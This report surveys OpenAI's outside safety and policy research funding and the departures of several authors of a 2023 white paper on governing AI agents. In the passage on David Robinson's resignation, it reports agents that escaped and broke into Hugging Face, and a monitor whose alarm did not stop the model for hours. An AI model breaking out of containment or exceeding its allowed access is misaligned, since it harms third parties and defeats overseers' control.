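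Each grant was worth $5,000 to $100,000, and there was enough money for 20 grants of the maximum size. Applicants had 18 days to submit a proposal. OpenAI suggested topics such as how people in different cultures express distress, how a chatbot should talk to someone who is grieving, and whether safeguards recognize slang. It wanted datasets, scoring guides and other results that could inform its own safety work. OpenAI wrote in a January 2026 update to *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) that it had notified the successful applicants, but it did not name them.

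### The Alignment Project and the Safety Fellowship

OpenAI's next large contribution to alignment research was $7.5 million (£5.6 million) for the Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The institute launched the project in July 2025 with support from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and others. OpenAI and Microsoft were among the partners that joined in February 2026. OpenAI's contribution was about a fifth of the £27 million total.

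The Institute received applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. The Alignment Project's 2025 grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and it can also provide computing power. OpenAI said its money would increase the number of projects but not influence which ones were chosen, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. With the Fast Grants, OpenAI had set the research agenda and run the program itself.

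The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three of the projects. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives to AI, including what a system should remember or deliberately forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose behavior follows a known probability distribution. If it works at scale, developers might predict what kind of model their training will produce and steer the training away from misaligned solutions.

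OpenAI also started its own program, the Safety Fellowship, announced on April 6, 2026. Outside researchers work on a safety project from September 14, 2026, to February 5, 2027, and must produce a substantial result such as a paper or dataset. OpenAI provides mentors and API credits but no access to its internal systems. Fellows receive $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month in computing, according to crypto.news' *OpenAI launches paid safety fellowship*. The weekly pay totals roughly $80,000 over the fellowship.

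"Agentic oversight" is one of the fellowship's priority areas. None of OpenAI's other new programs since 2023 focuses on governing agents, so the fellowship is the closest OpenAI has come to repeating the December 2023 call under its own name. The Next Web noted that the announcement came hours after *The New Yorker* reported on the dissolution of OpenAI's safety teams, and questioned whether outside fellows could replace researchers inside the company.

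### Economic policy and young people

The industrial policy grants followed an April 2026 paper in which OpenAI proposed ways to share the benefits of AI. OpenAI invited others to test and challenge its ideas, and in August it chose 14 projects. *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026) summarizes them. The projects run for six months, with results due in 2027. Cash funding averages about $71,000 per project.

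The American recipients come from across the political spectrum, as Chalfant (2026) noted in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*. The conservative American Enterprise Institute and the liberal Urban Institute are planning for different levels of job disruption. The Progressive Policy Institute is designing "livelihood insurance", which would pay out when a whole occupation changes. The Tax Foundation is comparing ways to raise revenue if AI shifts income from wages to profits, a subject in which OpenAI has a financial interest.

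In a project close to the white paper's concerns, the Institute for Security and Technology is studying AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves. It plans to define warning signs that this process is out of control, create a common way for AI companies to classify incidents, and set rules for when to alert governments.

The teen development program, also funded by OpenAI Group PBC, has much larger awards of up to $1 million each. Proposals can cover the effects of AI on the friendships, emotions and sense of identity of people aged 13 to 17, or test safeguards. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) lists independence among the criteria, including the ability to produce trustworthy findings whether or not they favor AI companies. OpenAI may also prefer studies of ChatGPT. Researchers must send OpenAI an interim update and a final report, but they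 do not have to publish anything. As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not seem to have announced the recipients.

In November 2026 OpenAI pledged $2 million to an international research network on AI and children, connected with the Paris Peace Forum, and accepted stricter terms than it did for the teen grants. The network's researchers keep control of their conclusions, and the findings will be public even if they are negative or inconclusive, according to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*. This gives the public a better chance of learning about unwelcome results.

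A month earlier, OpenAI had pledged $5 million to help mathematicians evaluate AI-produced research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026), the money is part of a $15 million effort with Anthropic and the Simons Foundation, which supports basic science.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The Foundation works on a larger scale than the company's grant programs. It has committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", its term for reducing the risks of AI. The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits* noted that the Foundation had not said how quickly it would spend the money. In September 2026 it announced more than $125 million for public health and biology datasets, which Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) describe in *Public Data for Health*.

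In mid-2026 the Foundation was also finalizing more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI*. The grants cover preventing engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. For model safety, the Foundation wants to support independent evaluators, public infrastructure for checking models in use, and alignment research. Zaremba says OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, and that the Foundation now considers this only one part of the problem. In October 2026 the essay was still the latest item about the program linked from the OpenAI Foundation's home page.

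## The policy research team and where the white paper's authors went

At least two of the four 2023 grant programs had close ties to OpenAI's policy research team, which studied the governance and social effects of AI. Miles Brundage led the team and was one of the white paper's three lead authors, with Yonadav Shavit and Sandhini Agarwal. Their 13 co-authors included Tyna Eloundou and Teddy Lee, who wrote OpenAI's closing report on Democratic Inputs; Lama Ahmad, who led public input projects; and Rosie Campbell, who seems to have run the agentic AI grants. The Superalignment Fast Grants came from a separate team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike.

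OpenAI's web page for the paper by Shavit and colleagues lists the same authors as the PDF, except that it names Andrea Vallone instead of Alex Beutel.

### From policy research to AGI Readiness

Brundage spent more than six years at OpenAI, starting as a research scientist. He describes his teams' work in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, a post from October 2024. The teams started OpenAI's program of red-teaming by outside experts and drove the first several system cards, the reports on risks and safeguards that OpenAI publishes with its models. Their research covered the social effects of language models and agents, the regulation of advanced AI, and "compute governance", which means controlling AI through the computing hardware it needs. Chips are easier to regulate than software or data because governments can detect and count advanced chips, and very few companies make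 them.

Brundage later became senior advisor for AGI readiness, with a team of the same name. He advised OpenAI's executives and board on whether the company was ready to handle increasingly powerful AI, and whether the rest of the world was ready to do so, including by regulating OpenAI. The team was also working out how to describe levels of AI progress, because Brundage thought the term AGI wrongly implied a single threshold. An economic research group under Pamela Mishkin, another of the white paper's authors, belonged to the team until shortly before he left.

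Meyer (2024) reports in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that Brundage's new title came with a narrower job. He had once worked on safety testing methods and current questions of national and international governance, but by the end he dealt only with preparing for AGI. Meanwhile, OpenAI had hired policy executives with experience in government and politics, including Anna Makanju, a former national security official in the Obama administration, and the political strategist Chris Lehane. The economists moved under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. Meyer suggests that losing them may have finally prompted Brundage to leave. That is a guess, since Brundage did not mention it in his post or immediately answer Meyer's questions.

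### Why Brundage left

Brundage announced his resignation on October 23, 2024, and said that OpenAI was disbanding the AGI Readiness team. He gave several reasons and said it was hard to rank them.

One reason was that publishing had become difficult. OpenAI was so prominent, and people examined its publications from so many angles, that he could not write about everything he thought important. He considered some limits reasonable for a company and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules, but he said that "for me the constraints have become too much."

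Meyer reports this as a complaint that the limits had become increasingly restrictive. Brundage put it more mildly and did not say whether the rules had tightened or he had come to want more freedom. Two months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had been blunter, telling Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was fit to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

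Brundage also wanted to be less biased. He thought it was hard to be impartial about an organization while working closely with its people every day, and that the public was right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. The same objection applies to the white paper, whose authors all worked for a model developer.

Finally, he had done much of what he set out to do. He had told the executives and board where he saw gaps in OpenAI's preparations, and he thought he could do more to help the world prepare from outside the company. He believed neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI. He added that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute this, and that being unready now is different from being off track.

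Obsolete's *End of an Era* offers a more critical interpretation. It quotes a commenter who inferred that the executives had stopped listening, since Brundage would surely have had more advice to give. It also notes that he left when OpenAI was reportedly planning to restructure as a for-profit company. Neither point is strong evidence about his motives. The article adds that his friendly tone is hard to interpret, because a departing employee who criticizes a company in public puts pressure on it but may also discourage other safety-minded people from working there. Brundage plainly wanted such people to join, and he urged his remaining colleagues to speak up, telling them in his farewell message that people usually overestimate the downsides of raising concerns.

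An OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that the company fully supported Brundage's decision to resign and was "excited to learn from his work" (*OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness’ resigns*). OpenAI also offered his next organization funding, API credits and early access to models, and said it would not ask to review his work before publication. Brundage had not decided whether to accept. Much as with OpenAI's grants to other researchers, the support would have made some research easier, but it might have compromised his independence or made him look less independent.

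### Brundage's work on auditing

In 2025 Brundage co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that wants outside auditors to examine every leading AI company. It launched publicly on January 15, 2026. Fortune (2026) described its purpose as stopping AI companies from evaluating their own work. According to The Decoder, AVERI had raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies.

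Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes audits in which auditors verify what a company says about its own safety and security and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Brundage told Alan Rozenshtein in an April 2026 episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws* that AVERI wants auditors to look at the whole organization, not only at individual models.

His case for this starts from a problem he described when he left OpenAI. A company may cut corners on safety because it expects its rivals to do the same and has no way to check. If outsiders could verify each company's precautions, careful companies would have less reason to fear being undercut. But an auditor needs to see valuable secrets, some of which could be dangerous if they leaked. Brundage compared this to arms control, where countries must prove they are keeping an agreement without revealing sensitive information.

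Audits could also show, before any accident, whether a company meets the baseline of good practice proposed in the white paper, which included no way to check this. No company has to accept an audit unless a government requires it, but The Decoder noted that business customers and insurers could insist on audits too.

AVERI set out its proposals in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a long paper by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026). Steven Adler, who also contributed to the white paper, is a co-author, though according to the paper its authors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

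### Campbell, Adler and Vallone

Rosie Campbell left OpenAI about a month after Brundage. She had joined in mid-2021 to help set up safety policies for the API and later moved to policy research, where she worked on tests for dangerous capabilities, whether AI systems could be sentient, and the governance of agents. In a message to her colleagues, she gave Brundage's departure and the end of the AGI Readiness team as reasons for leaving. She was glad that OpenAI had supported unusual policy research, but she no longer saw a place for herself to do it there. She had also been unsettled by changes at the company over the previous year and by the loss of many people who had shaped its culture.

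Campbell asked those who remained to consider that OpenAI's current approach to safety might not be enough for the much more powerful systems it expected to build. She planned to take a break before choosing her next job. The questions she wanted to explore included how far testing can go as a way of governing AI and how people might cooperate with AI systems that have something like goals.

Adler's exit became public in January 2025. Fortune (2025) reported his warning that AI laboratories were taking a risky gamble with humanity in the race to AGI. He was therefore objecting to the direction of the whole industry, whereas Campbell's message was mostly about OpenAI.

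Andrea Vallone left about a year after Brundage, according to Gizmodo. By then Vallone was leading OpenAI's safety research related to mental health, a subject on which the company began offering outside grants in December 2025.

### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson left OpenAI in October 2026 and criticized it more openly than the white paper's other departing authors had. His name is common, but two profiles match. The Knight First Amendment Institute's profile of David G. Robinson, the name used in the white paper, says the scholar co-founded Upturn, a group working on justice in the use of technology, and then worked at Cornell and Apple University. The Org's profile of David Robinson gives the same history for an OpenAI employee who joined in May 2023, seven months before the white paper appeared.

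Robinson ran the work on "safety transparency", turning OpenAI's technical findings and decisions into documents outsiders could understand. His team wrote the system cards, and he was the main drafter of the second version of the company's Preparedness Framework, according to 程 (2026), in *OpenAI安全团队持续地震！负责人离职，三名员工因泄密被开*. The framework sets out which tests and safeguards a model needs once it reaches a given level of dangerous capability.

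Robinson explained his resignation in an essay for *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) quotes his view that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough". He mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a system, watching for problems and then strengthening its safeguards. Robinson argued that this method guarantees periodic failures that grow as the systems become more powerful. He wanted precautions closer to those of nuclear power and aviation.

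He criticized the organization more than the people in it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him describing his former colleagues as smart and hard-working. But he wrote that in three and a half years he had not knowingly met one with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe, running a nuclear reactor without a meltdown, or helping a financial system grow without a crash.

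He also said that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI accidentally let loose a group of agents, which broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The company tightened its safeguards, but they soon failed again. A monitoring system raised an alarm but didn't shut the model down, and someone stopped the training run by hand two and a half hours later, according to 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*. The white paper treats automatic monitoring and the ability to stop an agent as separate practices. OpenAI had both in this case, but the alarm didn't lead to a shutdown quickly enough.

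Robinson proposed that AI companies learn from industries that already manage catastrophic risks and that, before building much more capable systems, they develop the science needed to ensure that a model behaves safely when nobody is watching. He thought the pressure would have to come from outside the companies, because employees rushing from one launch to the next rarely had time to consider changes this large.

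An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down." The statement addresses the charge that OpenAI never slows down, but not Robinson's point about missing expertise. A week after the essay appeared, Robinson repeated in an American public radio interview that OpenAI's culture was broken (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

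### Whether the work ended or moved

At least five of the 16 authors on OpenAI's web page have left the company. Their departures alone do not show that their research stopped, because people change jobs often in this industry. Obsolete checked four papers that Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020 and found that only five of the 29 authors who worked at OpenAI at the time were still there in October 2024. The table shows where different parts of the work went.

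| Work | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Economic research | Moved to OpenAI's chief economist in 2024 |
| Other AGI Readiness projects | Some went to the Mission Alignment team, which OpenAI disbanded in February 2026 |
| System cards | Continued under Robinson until he left in 2026 |
| Public input on model behavior | Continued in the Collective Alignment team, with Eloundou still contributing in August 2025 |
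| Policy for the most advanced AI | OpenAI created a Strategic Futures team in July 2026 |
| Independent policy research | Brundage and Adler continued it outside OpenAI |

Much of the work did move, but the general governance research had the least stable home. Joshua Achiam, who built the Mission Alignment team, was working with Brundage in 2024 to take over some of the AGI Readiness projects. The Next Web reported that OpenAI gave him the title of chief futurist when the Mission Alignment team ended. He left in July 2026, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026).

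The Strategic Futures team may fill some of the gap. Its first head, a fellow at a Washington think tank, announced the job in the Foundation for American Innovation's *That Untravell'd World* (2026) and described a small team that would report to the chief strategy officer and shape OpenAI's policy on frontier AI from within. Shaping a company's policy is a different job from publishing research that others can use to judge the company. The white paper did some of both, since it openly discussed problems that OpenAI had not solved.

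Brundage thought some policy research is better done outside AI companies, and that this is true of policy more often than of technical safety work. AVERI can criticize OpenAI without asking its permission. But Brundage acknowledged he would lose access to some information about the most advanced systems. Outsiders rely for much of that information on system cards, which come from Robinson's old team. OpenAI had not announced Robinson's successor when news of his departure broke.
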